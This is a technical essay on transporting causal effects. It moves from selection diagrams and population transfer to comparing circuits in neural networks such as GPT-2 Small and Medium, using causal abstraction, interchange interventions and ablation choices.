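Investigators who have a formula but doubt one of its assumptions can calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) derives bounds on the target effect that depend on how far the assumptions fail. If the average outcome under each treatment may differ between source and target by up to δ, the estimated effect can be wrong by up to 2δ. For the original drug, which raises recovery by ten points, a difference of more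 than five points under each treatment could reverse the conclusion.

### When nobody knows the diagram

The method that Lelova and colleagues propose for this case needs records from the target that include both treated and untreated people, so it could not help with Russian roulette in New York. The method looks for a set of variables Z, all fixed before treatment, for which

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z).

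The left side comes from the source's trial and the right side from the target's records, so researchers can compare them directly. The two sides are equal if Z is S-admissible and blocks all confounding between treatment and outcome. Either side then gives the effect in the target, and researchers can combine both kinds of data to estimate it more precisely.

The converse needs an extra assumption, because two errors could cancel. Suppose 65% of a group recover under treatment in the Los Angeles trial, while the true figure for New York is 75%. If confounding in New York lowers the recorded rate by ten points, the trial and the records both give 65%, and both are wrong for New York. Lelova and colleagues assume that such coincidences do not happen. They also assume that the trial and the records cover the same variables and that every combination of values has positive probability.

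The method scores a set by how well the target's records predict the trial's results. It starts with a 50% chance that the set is valid. Suppose the records show very precisely that 90% of treated young people recover, and the trial treated 20 young people. If the set is valid, the chance that exactly 18 of them recover is 28.5%. If it is not, the records don't help predict the result, so the method treats every recovery rate as equally likely, and the chance is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. 18 recoveries would therefore raise the probability that the set is valid to 86%, while 13 would lower it to 4%. The full method makes this comparison across all groups and treatments at once.

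Trying every set would take too long when there are many variables. Lelova and colleagues prove that if any valid set exists, one exists within the outcome's Markov boundary, which is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. Their algorithm adds or removes one variable at a time within this boundary until the score stops improving. It returns an estimate only if the best set is more likely valid than not. For discrete variables, they also prove that with unlimited data, the computed probability that a set is valid goes to 1 for valid sets and 0 for the rest.

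In simulations with 5,000 target records and between 50 and 300 trial participants, the method reliably picked out the one valid set among four candidates. In a second simulated system, where adjusting for every recorded variable introduced bias, the method predicted outcomes in the target better than approaches that always adjust for all of them.

In a harder test, Lelova and colleagues altered data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers so that no valid set existed. When the largest distortion affected 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of variables in all 20 runs, even with 50 trial participants. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the set in only 5 of 20 runs with 50 participants and 10 of 20 with 1,000. A rival test at its strictest setting rejected it in all 20 runs with 300 participants. So the method can easily miss a difference between populations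 that is confined to a small group.

It also misses some transfers that a diagram would allow. If treatment and outcome share a hidden cause in the target, no set can block the confounding, and the method returns nothing. An investigator with a diagram could still reweight the trial's results by age, but there is no reliable way to tell from these data alone that age is S-admissible.

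## Putting two neural networks into one diagram

Every method described so far, including the one that works without a diagram, assumes that the source and the target have the same variables. If the variables are attention heads, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium do not meet this assumption. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and GPT-2 Medium has 384, in 24 layers of 16. Even if every head in GPT-2 Small could be paired one-to-one with a head in GPT-2 Medium, 240 heads in GPT-2 Medium would be left unpaired. Heads cannot be paired by number either, because the numbering in one network has no relation to the numbering in the other.

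### Why head numbers do not match

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, swapping heads 9.4 and 9.9 in GPT-2 Small, along with their weights, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favour any slot within a layer. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no reason to expect the same slot to do the same job in two networks, even if they share an architecture and training data. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott adds that the layer number is still meaningful because layers run in a fixed order.

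Suppose an investigator uses head numbers as variables and compares GPT-2 Small with a copy whose heads have been shuffled within each layer. The two networks give the same output on every prompt. But almost every numbered head has a different function in the copy, so its variable needs an S-node, and the investigator can infer next to nothing about the copy from experiments on the original.

The values also differ in size, because each head adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream in GPT-2 Small and 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium. An activation recorded in one network therefore cannot be inserted into the other, and do(x) in one has no direct equivalent in the other.

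### From heads to roles

A role-level variable describes what a component does, such as which name it copies, so it can exist in two networks with different parts. Building a diagram from such variables takes three steps:

1. Write a small causal model of the task whose variables are roles, with values that make sense in either network.
2. In each network, assign a group of components to each role, and specify how to translate the group's activations into the role's values.
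3. Test each translation by intervening on the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network they built by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. It should output "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables, Y1 for whether the first pair matches and Y2 for whether the second does, and outputs whether Y1 equals Y2. The network's first hidden layer has eight neurons, and Geiger and colleagues assign the first four to Y1 and the last four to Y2.

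When the network receives the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In a second input, (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair matches. If we record the activations of the last four neurons on this second input and insert them into the first run, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "true", and it does. This procedure, called an interchange intervention, works like activation patching, except that the role-level model predicts what each swap should do.

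The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of an original and a donor, and 531,441 when Y1 and Y2 take their values from separate donors. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

### The definition of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues define an alignment between a network L and a role-level model H as two things:

- a division of the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, with one non-empty group for each role and one group, possibly empty, for everything that no role uses;
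- a map for each role from its group's activations to the role's values. Some activations may have no value, but every value must have at least one activation.

The maps translate a complete state of the network into a state of the role-level model. Let τ be this translation, and let ω be the corresponding translation of interventions on whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

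```
τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)
```

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the small model.

Any alignment breaks down into three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For the name movers in GPT-2 Small, this means ignoring heads without a role, treating heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as one variable, and treating all activations that copy "Mary" as a single value.

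The S-inhibition heads signal both a name and a position to avoid. If these are two variables, the same heads cannot belong to both, because the groups must not overlap. Geiger and colleagues handle such cases by first rewriting the activations in new coordinates, for example by rotating them, so that each signal has its own axes. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation from data. When researchers trained a network on the shapes task instead of building it by hand, the algorithm was not apparent from its weights, but the method found a rotation under which the algorithm fitted the network.

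This definition relates one network to one role-level model, but a selection diagram needs two such relations. The investigator writes a model H for the source network and a model H* for the target, with the same roles, values and arrows, and tests each against its own network. A role needs an S-node if its function in H may differ from its function in H*. If the same H fits both networks exactly, there are no S-nodes.

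### What approximate agreement leaves open

Exact agreement is all or nothing, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It combines a measure of similarity between two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a summary statistic such as the average. One special case is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the role-level model give the same output.

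This score depends heavily on the choice of swaps. If the donor is always the same as the original input, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. In the shapes task, mapping Y2 to four neurons that play no part in the answer would still score 56%. Swapping those neurons changes nothing, and the algorithm also predicts no change whenever the two inputs have the same value of Y2. A random pair of shapes matches a third of the time, so the two inputs have the same value in 1/9 + 4/9 = 56% of cases.

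A high average can hide a systematic failure. An accuracy of 95% may mean occasional errors on every sentence template or total failure on one in twenty. Errors can also add up across networks. If the same role-level model matches the source network on 90% of swaps and the target network on 90%, the two networks may disagree on up to 20% of swaps, even though a diagram without S-nodes represents the networks as identical.

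Anything the roles don't capture becomes part of the outside inputs. Because all of a network's activations come from the same prompt, what one role leaves out may correlate with what another leaves out. If so, the diagram needs a double-headed arrow between the two roles, and one such arrow can make an effect impossible to transport.

### Choosing which components to compare

Searching for an alignment has to start with a guess about which components correspond. Trott, a cognitive scientist, proposes five "axes of correspondence". He takes the idea from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells in different brains by features such as gene expression, presumed function and connections.

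| Axis | Example of a claim about two networks |
|---|---|
| **Functional** | Both contain heads that do X, wherever those heads are |
| **Positional** | The heads that do X sit about halfway through the layers |
| **Developmental** | The heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| **Relational** | The heads that do X come in the layer after heads that do Y |
| **Configurational** | The weights of the heads that do X lie in the same region of weight space |

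Trott regards the functional axis as the minimum standard, and probably the only strictly necessary axis, for saying that two circuits implement the same function. Different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, as happens in evolution, so two circuits can do the same job even if they are in different layers or appear at different points in training. Sharing a position does not make two circuits the same if they do different jobs.

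Trott still finds the other axes useful. A match on several of them makes it more plausible that two circuits are alike, and a mismatch can be informative if it accompanies another difference between the networks, such as size. Researchers have found that induction heads match across networks on every axis except the configurational one, which he thinks nobody has examined.

In a selection diagram, the variables come from the functional axis, and the relational axis suggests the arrows between them. A head's position can rule out some arrows, because a head cannot influence an earlier layer or another head in its own layer. A match in training history or weights is at most evidence that two mechanisms are alike and that an S-node is unnecessary, so it is not drawn in the diagram.

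Matching components by function can be circular. Trott's blog post gives an example of a functional match, in which knocking out each circuit changes behaviour in a similar way. If investigators pair components because removing them has the same effect, they learn nothing by then "transporting" that effect. Interchange interventions on the target raise a similar problem, since they are experiments on a system that the theory assumes nobody has experimented on.

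These experiments can still save work if they are narrower or easier to run than the one whose result researchers want. For example, researchers might test one role at a time on short prompts, then transport the effect of disabling several roles at once on long documents. If they cannot intervene on the target at all, they have to identify roles from what the heads attend to and write, which is weaker evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that being able to read information from a component does not show that the network uses it.

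### One behaviour, many valid circuits

Even perfect scores may not single out one set of roles. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test very many explanations. Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

To find circuits, they first ran every possible subnetwork on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

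Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that implemented them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a combined 159 mappings to groups of neurons. They count 56 XOR algorithms that a network of this depth could implement, so these two were a small sample.

The choice of algorithm determines the variables in the diagram. A network can compute XOR as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", which has the intermediate variables "A or B" and "A and B". It can also compute XOR as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which has neither. An S-node at "A or B" in a model of the first algorithm therefore has no counterpart in a model of the second.

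Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

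Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They could not enumerate circuits in the earlier layers, but any valid circuit there could continue into each of the 3,209.

These counts are inflated because two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count as two. But the search in the larger experiments also missed some explanations, because it covered only fairly sparse circuits and excluded gates that spanned several neurons. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

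Once an experimenter has specified which activations to set, to what values and on which prompts, the intervention has a single effect, which may be transportable. A circuit, however, may be one of many that fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of ablating a circuit as an effect "for the chosen ablation, not yet a unique localisation". In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They recommend stating the exact quantity measured, the kind of intervention, and which rival explanations the evidence cannot tell apart.

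Two teams could study identical copies of one network, report different valid circuits, and conclude that the copies work differently. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing one role-level model first and testing it in both networks.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by testing whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of a variant of the other network. The score is 0 when the variant of the same network is always closer, and 1 when each is closer equally often.

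To test the score, Sun and Toneva coded six algorithms for checking whether a list of numbers is a permutation. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks that sorted the list scored only 0.01 on average against networks that counted its entries. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 networks scored 0.13 on average against Pythia, another family of language networks, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies they cite, which found the same circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one across the Pythia networks.

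The method has limits as a basis for transport. The investigator must know each network's circuit to alter the parts outside it, and still has to construct the diagram, because a high score does not identify the shared variables.

### Ablation in two networks

"Ablating a component" can also refer to several interventions. Zero ablation and mean ablation are both do(x), with different values of x. Resampling, which inserts the component's activation on a randomly chosen prompt, is a soft intervention. The following invented networks show why this matters. In each, a component has activation h, and later components turn h into the output:

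| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| **Values of h across prompts** | −1 or 1, equally often | 4 or 6, equally often |
| **Output** | h | h − 5 |
| **Output after zero ablation** | 0 | −5 |
| **Output after mean ablation** | 0 | 0 |
| **Output after resampling** | −1 or 1 at random | −1 or 1 at random |

The two networks perform the same computation with different baselines. Zero is the component's average value in the first network, but setting the component to zero in the second pushes the output far outside its normal range. Comparing the networks by zero ablation would therefore show a large difference unrelated to the component's role.

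Mean ablation works here only because the output is a linear function of h. Suppose the outputs were |h| and |h − 5| instead. Every prompt would give an output of 1 in both networks. Resampling would leave the output at 1, but mean ablation would change it to 0, which no prompt produces. If one laboratory used mean ablation on the first network and another used resampling on the second, they would report a difference between two networks that work in the same way.

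Causal abstraction suggests which interventions to compare. Geiger and colleagues note that an alignment built from interchange interventions maps only activations that some input produces. In the second network, no input produces an activation of 0 or the mean value of 5, so zero ablation and mean ablation have no role-level meaning, whereas swapping in an activation from a real prompt always does. If both alignments hold, the same pair of prompts therefore produces the same role-level intervention in both networks, even though the inserted vectors have different lengths. When a role involves several heads, their activations should all come from the same donor prompt, because activations from different prompts may form a combination that no prompt produces.

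Swapping tests something different from removal. Resampling the S-inhibition heads makes them signal some other name or position, but the researcher may want to know what would happen if they signalled nothing. The researcher can test this by including "no repetition" among the role's values and using donor prompts that produce it. The reference prompts with three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used for mean ablation in GPT-2 Small would work.

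### A role-level diagram for the indirect-object task

The seven roles in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found can serve as variables, together with the prompt and the output. The output is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It has the same meaning in any network with the same vocabulary, since a difference of 3.56 always makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. One possible diagram is:

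```
Previous-token → Induction → S-inhibition
Duplicate-token → S-inhibition
S-inhibition → Name movers    S-inhibition → Negative    S-inhibition → Backup
Name movers → Negative        Name movers → Backup
Name movers → Output          Negative → Output          Backup → Output
Prompt → every role and Output
```

The diagram has to include the prompt because every role depends on it. If the investigator left it out, double-headed arrows would connect all the other variables.

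Merging heads into roles can create a loop, which a selection diagram does not allow. The backup heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which gives the arrow from Name movers to Backup. But backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 come before name mover 10.0 and could influence it, which would add the reverse arrow. The diagram omits this reverse arrow on the assumption that the influence is negligible. An investigator who doubts this assumption can split the roles by layer. The negative and backup heads need a similar assumption, since both groups have members in layers 10 and 11.

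An S-node at each variable would assert the following:

| S-node at | What may differ in the target |
|---|---|
| **Prompt** | The mix of sentences, names and word orders in the test |
| **Previous-token** | How reliably the heads record, at the next token, which name came before it |
| **Duplicate-token** | How the heads detect that a name has occurred before |
| **Induction** | How the heads turn the previous-token record into a signal of repetition |
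| **S-inhibition** | How the heads combine the two incoming signals, or whether they pass on both the name and the position to avoid |
| **Name movers** | How strongly the heads respond to the S-inhibition signal, or what they attend to and copy |
| **Negative** | How strongly the heads write against a name |
| **Backup** | How far the heads take over when the name movers are out |
| **Output** | How the contributions combine, including anything added by components without a role |

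Many visible differences between two networks do not require an S-node. If GPT-2 Medium had five name movers instead of three, and they were in later layers, the role would still have the same mechanism as long as the five together responded to the prompt and the S-inhibition signal in the same way. A weaker signal from the S-inhibition heads would also change the name movers' behavior, but only S-inhibition would need the S-node. In GPT-2 Small, the position signal matters more than the name signal. If the name signal mattered more in the target even though the S-inhibition heads sent the same two signals, the S-node would belong at Name movers, which read them.

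An S-node can also reflect a change in components that have no role in the diagram. Leaving out a component links its causes directly to its effects, so the remaining functions include what it computes. For example, GPT-2 Small needs its MLPs for the task, but the diagram omits them. If an MLP in the target changes the duplicate-token signal before it reaches the S-inhibition heads, S-inhibition needs an S-node even if its heads work exactly as they do in the source.

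If the target has no backup heads, the alignment fails, because every role needs at least one component and each of its values needs an activation. The investigator can drop Backup from both role-level models, so that the function for Output in the source includes what the backup heads compute. The S-node then goes at Output, and the diagram no longer shows that the difference comes from backup heads.

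The evidence is mixed on whether the name movers differ between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The studies that Sun and Toneva cite treat the two networks as having the same circuit, but Wang and colleagues saw heads in GPT-2 Medium that act directly on the output without attending to either name. An investigator who takes that observation seriously should put an S-node at Name movers, because an unnecessary S-node is safer than a missing one.

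## Which effects transfer between networks: three cases

How much transfers between two networks depends on how they are related, because that determines where the S-nodes go. This section covers three cases: the networks have identical weights and differ only in their prompts, one is a fine-tuned copy of the other with some layers frozen, or they were trained separately and have entirely different weights. The conclusions for each case come from applying the theorems to networks, and researchers have not published them as findings about networks.

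### The same network on different prompts

Suppose researchers have ablated a head on one set of prompts and want to know how much the same ablation would reduce performance on another set. The weights are the same, so every function is the same. The prompt is the network's only outside input, so only the distribution of prompts can differ, and the selection diagram has a single S-node, pointing to the prompt.

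Suppose the prompts come from two templates, A and B. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by an average of 2.0 on template A and 0.5 on template B. The source set is half A and half B, so the average drop there is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the target set is 20% A and 80% B, the average drop there is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80.

This is the reweighting formula for age, with the template in place of age and an average in place of a probability. It is valid if the template is S-admissible, which holds when both sets fill in each template in the same way. The researchers then only have to count how often each template occurs in the target set, without running the network on that set.

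The full prompt is always S-admissible here, because the same network with the same head ablated gives the same output for the same prompt. But conditioning on the full prompt only works if every target prompt occurs in the source set, in which case the researchers already have the results. A template is more useful because it recurs with different names and places, but it may leave out details that affect the output.

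Suppose the head matters only when the two mentions of the repeated name are close together, so that ablating it causes a drop of 2.5 when the gap is short and no drop when the gap is long. Whoever wrote the source prompts chose the gap first, then mostly used template A for short gaps and template B for long ones. Short gaps make up 80% of the A prompts and 20% of the B prompts, so the average drop is 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. In the target set, half the prompts again have short gaps, but the writer chose the template without regard to the gap, using A for 20% of prompts. The true average drop in the target is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, the same as in the source. Reweighting by template would incorrectly give 0.80.

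The gap corresponds to age here, and the template to language skill. The mistake is easier to fix with prompts than with people, because researchers who still have the text can go back and measure the gap. They may also see a sign of the mistake in the source results, where ablation causes a drop of 2.5 on some template A prompts and no drop on others. But it is hard to know which of a prompt's many features to measure.

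Which effects transfer depends on the component and the task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps to answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually changed the network's preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one (in this example, from Scar to Simba). The effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions. A researcher could therefore pool results from different wordings of one question, but not use them to predict the effect on another question.

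Yavuz also found an effect that transferred well because the neurons involved had nearly constant activations. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language network, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers to questions about capital cities by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their median size was about 2.5 and they typically varied by only about 0.1 between questions. Successful transfer does not show what a component contributes, and Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carried information about any particular city.

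### Fine-tuning with frozen layers

Researchers can sometimes verify that two networks share a mechanism by comparing their weights. A component with identical weights in both networks computes the same function, so it needs no S-node. A component whose weights differ may still compute the same function, but the difference is enough reason to add an S-node.

Suppose the source is GPT-2 Small, the target is a fine-tuned copy, and both receive the same prompts. If fine-tuning changed only layers 6 to 11, the activations in layers 0 to 5 are identical in the two networks. The effect of ablating an early head on any activation in those layers therefore transfers directly, but its effect on the output does not, because the changed layers lie between the head and the output.

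Now suppose fine-tuning changed only the heads and MLPs in layers 0 to 5. The later layers read nothing except the residual stream as it enters layer 6. Call this the boundary state, B:

```
Prompt → Early layers → B → Late layers → Output
S → Early layers
```

B is S-admissible for the effect of ablating head 9.9 because every path from the S-node to the output goes through B. B has to include the residual stream at every token position, not just the last. Head 9.9 produces its answer at the last word by attending to earlier ones, so a change in the early layers can reach the head through the position of "Mary" even if the state at the last word is the same.

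Head 9.9 comes after B and cannot influence it, so the reweighting formula applies:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_b P(y | do(x), b) · P*(b).

The formula is hard to apply because it requires overlap, meaning that every boundary state that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. GPT-2 Small represents each of the 14 tokens in the sentence about Mary and John with 768 numbers, so the boundary state consists of 10,752 numbers. Two networks with different early layers will almost never produce the same 10,752 numbers.

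Researchers usually handle continuous variables by comparing similar cases instead of identical ones, but this also becomes harder as the number of measurements grows. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, explain why for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Their argument also applies to boundary states from two networks. If equal numbers of states from each network are mixed, and every state has at least a 10% chance of having come from either one, then no classifier can identify the source network with more than 90% accuracy. This requirement is hard to meet when the classifier can use thousands of numbers and fine-tuning may have left a slight trace in each.

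D'Amour and colleagues also derive a limit on the average evidence, measured as a log likelihood ratio, that a state can give about its origin. Under the 10% requirement, the limit is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, regardless of the number of measurements. But evidence accumulates with each measurement. If every number in the boundary state added 0.001 to the evidence from the previous ones, the total would be 10.75, about six times the limit.

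Overlap can still hold if the two groups differ only in a low-dimensional summary, for example if fine-tuning changed only the strength of one signal. Researchers can instead make an assumption about the output, such as that the late layers use only a few role-level values from the boundary state.

Networks also offer a remedy that has no counterpart in a study of people, which is to create the missing cases by experiment. Researchers can record a boundary state in the target, insert it into the source, and ablate head 9.9 there. The derivation is short:

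```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_b P*(y | do(x), b) · P*(b)        probability and Rule 3
              = Σ_b P*(y | do(x), do(b)) · P*(b)    Rule 2
              = Σ_b P(y | do(x), do(b)) · P*(b)     Rule 1
```

The derivation sets b before it moves from the target to the source so that it never conditions on a state the source does not produce. The late layers are the same in both networks, so the procedure amounts to running the second half of the target. It is useful when researchers have recordings of the target's activations but cannot intervene on the target.

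Interventions in the early layers are harder to transport because the boundary state then mediates their effect, as cholesterol does in the drug example. The mediator formula uses P*(z | x) in place of P*(z | do(x)), but in a network the prompt confounds X and Z.

The error can be large, as an invented example shows. Let X be 1 when a certain early head signals a repeated name, and let Z be 1 when a repetition signal reaches the boundary. Suppose the late layers produce a particular completion on 90% of prompts with Z = 1 and 30% of prompts with Z = 0, and the remaining variation comes from features of the prompt unrelated to repetition. Half the prompts repeat a name, and in the target X and Z are both 1 on exactly those prompts. P*(z = 1 | x = 1) is therefore 1, and the mediator formula predicts that setting X to 1 on every prompt would produce the completion 90% of the time. But suppose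 that after fine-tuning, the signal at the boundary comes from another head that also detects repetition. Setting X to 1 then leaves Z unchanged, so the completion actually occurs 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the time.

Pearl and Bareinboim suggest solving the problem of a confounded mediator with a second experiment, done in the target. Here that means running the target's early layers with X set to 1 and stopping at the boundary.

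Fine-tuning often changes every layer, and then comparing the weights no longer shows where S-nodes can be left out. A common origin is not enough to justify omitting them. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared networks that predict the next word with versions that others had retrained to fill in masked words anywhere in a text. For each network and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated influence on the output. On the indirect-object task, Qwen2.5-7B and its retrained version, Dream-Base-7B, shared about 320 of these connections. On Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, they shared only about 16.

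These figures are rough evidence about mechanisms, because a connection can be influential in both networks and still work differently in each. Kong and colleagues also say that the 1,000 connections are not complete circuits. The retraining changed the training objective as well as the data, so ordinary fine-tuning may alter less. Still, the same two networks shared twenty times as many connections on one task as on the other, so researchers would need a separate argument for each task before leaving out an S-node.

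### Networks trained independently

When two networks come from separate training runs, all their weights differ, so every component gets an S-node. Experiments on the source network then contribute nothing to conclusions about the target. To use those experiments, an investigator has to assume that some mechanisms, such as the name movers, play the same role in the same way in both networks, even though their weights differ.

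*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) formalises a similar assumption for systems that compute a result in steps, though it does not cover circuits inside trained networks. It uses a "discrepancy oracle", a function that compares any step in the target with any step in the source and returns 0 if they have the same mechanism and 1 otherwise. A mechanism can therefore reappear at a different position, as name movers might appear in a different layer. The paper's method treats the oracle's outputs as a prior guess and searches over alternatives.

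Suppose an investigator assumes that two independently trained networks differ only in their S-inhibition heads, and wants to know the effect of disabling the name movers. The investigator has to condition on both the S-inhibition signal and the prompt. The prompt influences both the signal and the output, so conditioning on the signal alone would open the path S → S-inhibition ← Prompt → Output. But on any one prompt, the source's signal has only one value, which may not match the target's.

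Setting the signal by experiment solves this problem too. For each prompt, the investigator records the target's signal, sets the source's signal to the same role-level value, and measures the effect of disabling the source's name movers. Suppose the source's signal is always strong, and disabling its name movers lowers the logit difference by 3.0. With the signal set to weak, disabling them lowers it by only 1.0, whatever the prompt. If the target's recorded signal is strong on 30% of prompts and weak on the rest, the expected drop in the target is 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.6. This estimate depends on the assumption that the other roles work the same way in both networks, and on the method for reading the target's signal.

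### Why recordings of the target are not enough

An investigator who makes no such assumption has only the target's own observations. These might seem sufficient, since every causal effect is identifiable in a diagram without hidden common causes, and recordings can include the prompt and every activation. To find the effect of setting an activation to h, the investigator would adjust for the prompt, u:

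P*(y | do(h)) = Σ_u P*(y | h, u) · P*(u).

This formula is valid under the graph, but nobody can evaluate it because the prompt fixes the activation. Predicting the effect of setting h to 0 on a prompt where it is normally 1 would require recordings of that prompt with h = 0, and none exist.

Take two networks in which the activations h and r are both 1 on prompts with a repeated name and 0 on all others. In one network, later layers read h and output 3h. In the other, they read r and output 3r:

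| | Network that reads h | Network that reads r |
|---|---|---|
| **Output with a repeated name** | 3 | 3 |
| **Output without one** | 0 | 0 |
| **Output with a repeated name, after setting h to 0** | 0 | 3 |

The recordings match on every prompt, so we can distinguish the two networks only by intervening on them or inspecting their weights.

*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) gives a general example of the same kind. It constructs two causal models with the same observational distribution, in which the treatments X1 and X2 are always equal because both copy one coin. Do-calculus implies that the effect of setting both treatments is identifiable. But if we set X1 to 0 and X2 to 1, the probability that both outcomes are 0 is 2/9 in one model and 5/18 in the other. (The paper prints 4/9 and 5/9, twice the correct values, because it leaves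 out the probability of a second, hidden coin. This doesn't affect the argument.) Kivva and colleagues conclude that do-calculus is sound only if the observed distribution gives every combination of values a positive probability.

*On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) traces the error to a step where derivations implicitly cancel a common factor, going from P1 · Q = P2 · Q to P1 = P2. This step fails when Q is zero, because both products are then zero whatever P1 and P2 are. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) notes that an event may have zero probability under observation but positive probability under intervention. Observations then don't determine the outcome of that event. Setting h to 0 on a prompt with a repeated name is one such event.

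Weaker versions of the requirement do not help much. For the ordinary identification problem, Shpitser and Pearl showed that it is enough for every value of the treatment to have a positive probability given the treatment's recorded causes. A network's activations do not meet this condition either, because their causes determine them. At a minimum, every value of the treatment must occur somewhere. Otherwise, as Chen and Darwiche (2024) prove in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, the effect of a treatment that influences the outcome is not identifiable from observations. Zero ablation can easily violate even this minimum condition. The capital-city neurons in Yavuz's study typically stayed far from zero, so recordings of them would not have revealed the 27% drop.

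Chen and Darwiche's result is for discrete variables, whereas activations are close to continuous. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) points out that with continuous variables, identification results can hold for almost all values and still fail at individual ones. An ablation usually sets a component to one exact value, such as zero or the mean, so an identification result may not hold at that value.

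Determinism can also make identification easier, which is Chen and Darwiche's main subject. Suppose a hidden variable confounds treatment and outcome, but a recorded variable determines the hidden one. Adjusting for the recorded variable then removes the confounding, even if nobody knows the function relating the two variables. In a network, the prompt determines every hidden activation, so adjusting for the prompt removes any confounding they cause. But the treatment still has to vary when the recorded variable is held fixed, and in a network the prompt determines the treatment too.

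Recording only a rough description of the prompt, such as its template, can restore that variation, but we still cannot tell from the data whether the network reads h or r. If the same template sometimes repeats a name and sometimes does not, h takes both values within it, and r changes along with h. The part of the prompt that changes them both is no longer recorded, so it becomes a hidden common cause.

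### Running the experiment on the target

One objection is that researchers with the target's weights do not need any of this. They can set h to 0 in the target and distinguish the two networks in the table with a single run.

For one effect in one open network, a direct measurement is more trustworthy than a transport formula, which is wrong if the diagram lacks a necessary S-node. The case for transport is stronger when there are many effects to measure. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and researchers would have to test each on many prompts. Joshi and colleagues note that people may also have to label the outputs.

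*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) predicts a network's circuit from a smaller network's, partly to avoid the computation needed for a new search. The predictions worked best when the two networks belonged to the same family and were close in size. Transfer saves computation only if the source results already exist or experiments on the source take less computation. Researchers should use some of the saved computation for a few experiments on the target, to test whether the mechanisms without S-nodes are the same in both networks.

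Restricted access is a limited argument for transport. A company that offers a network only through an online service may prevent outsiders from intervening on it, but it will probably also withhold the activations, which most of the formulas need. Outsiders can still reweight by template if they have run the ablation on an open copy of the same network, because that formula requires only the target's prompts. If the company shares recorded activations, for instance with an auditor, but does not allow interventions, the methods that use boundary states or role-level signals also become available.

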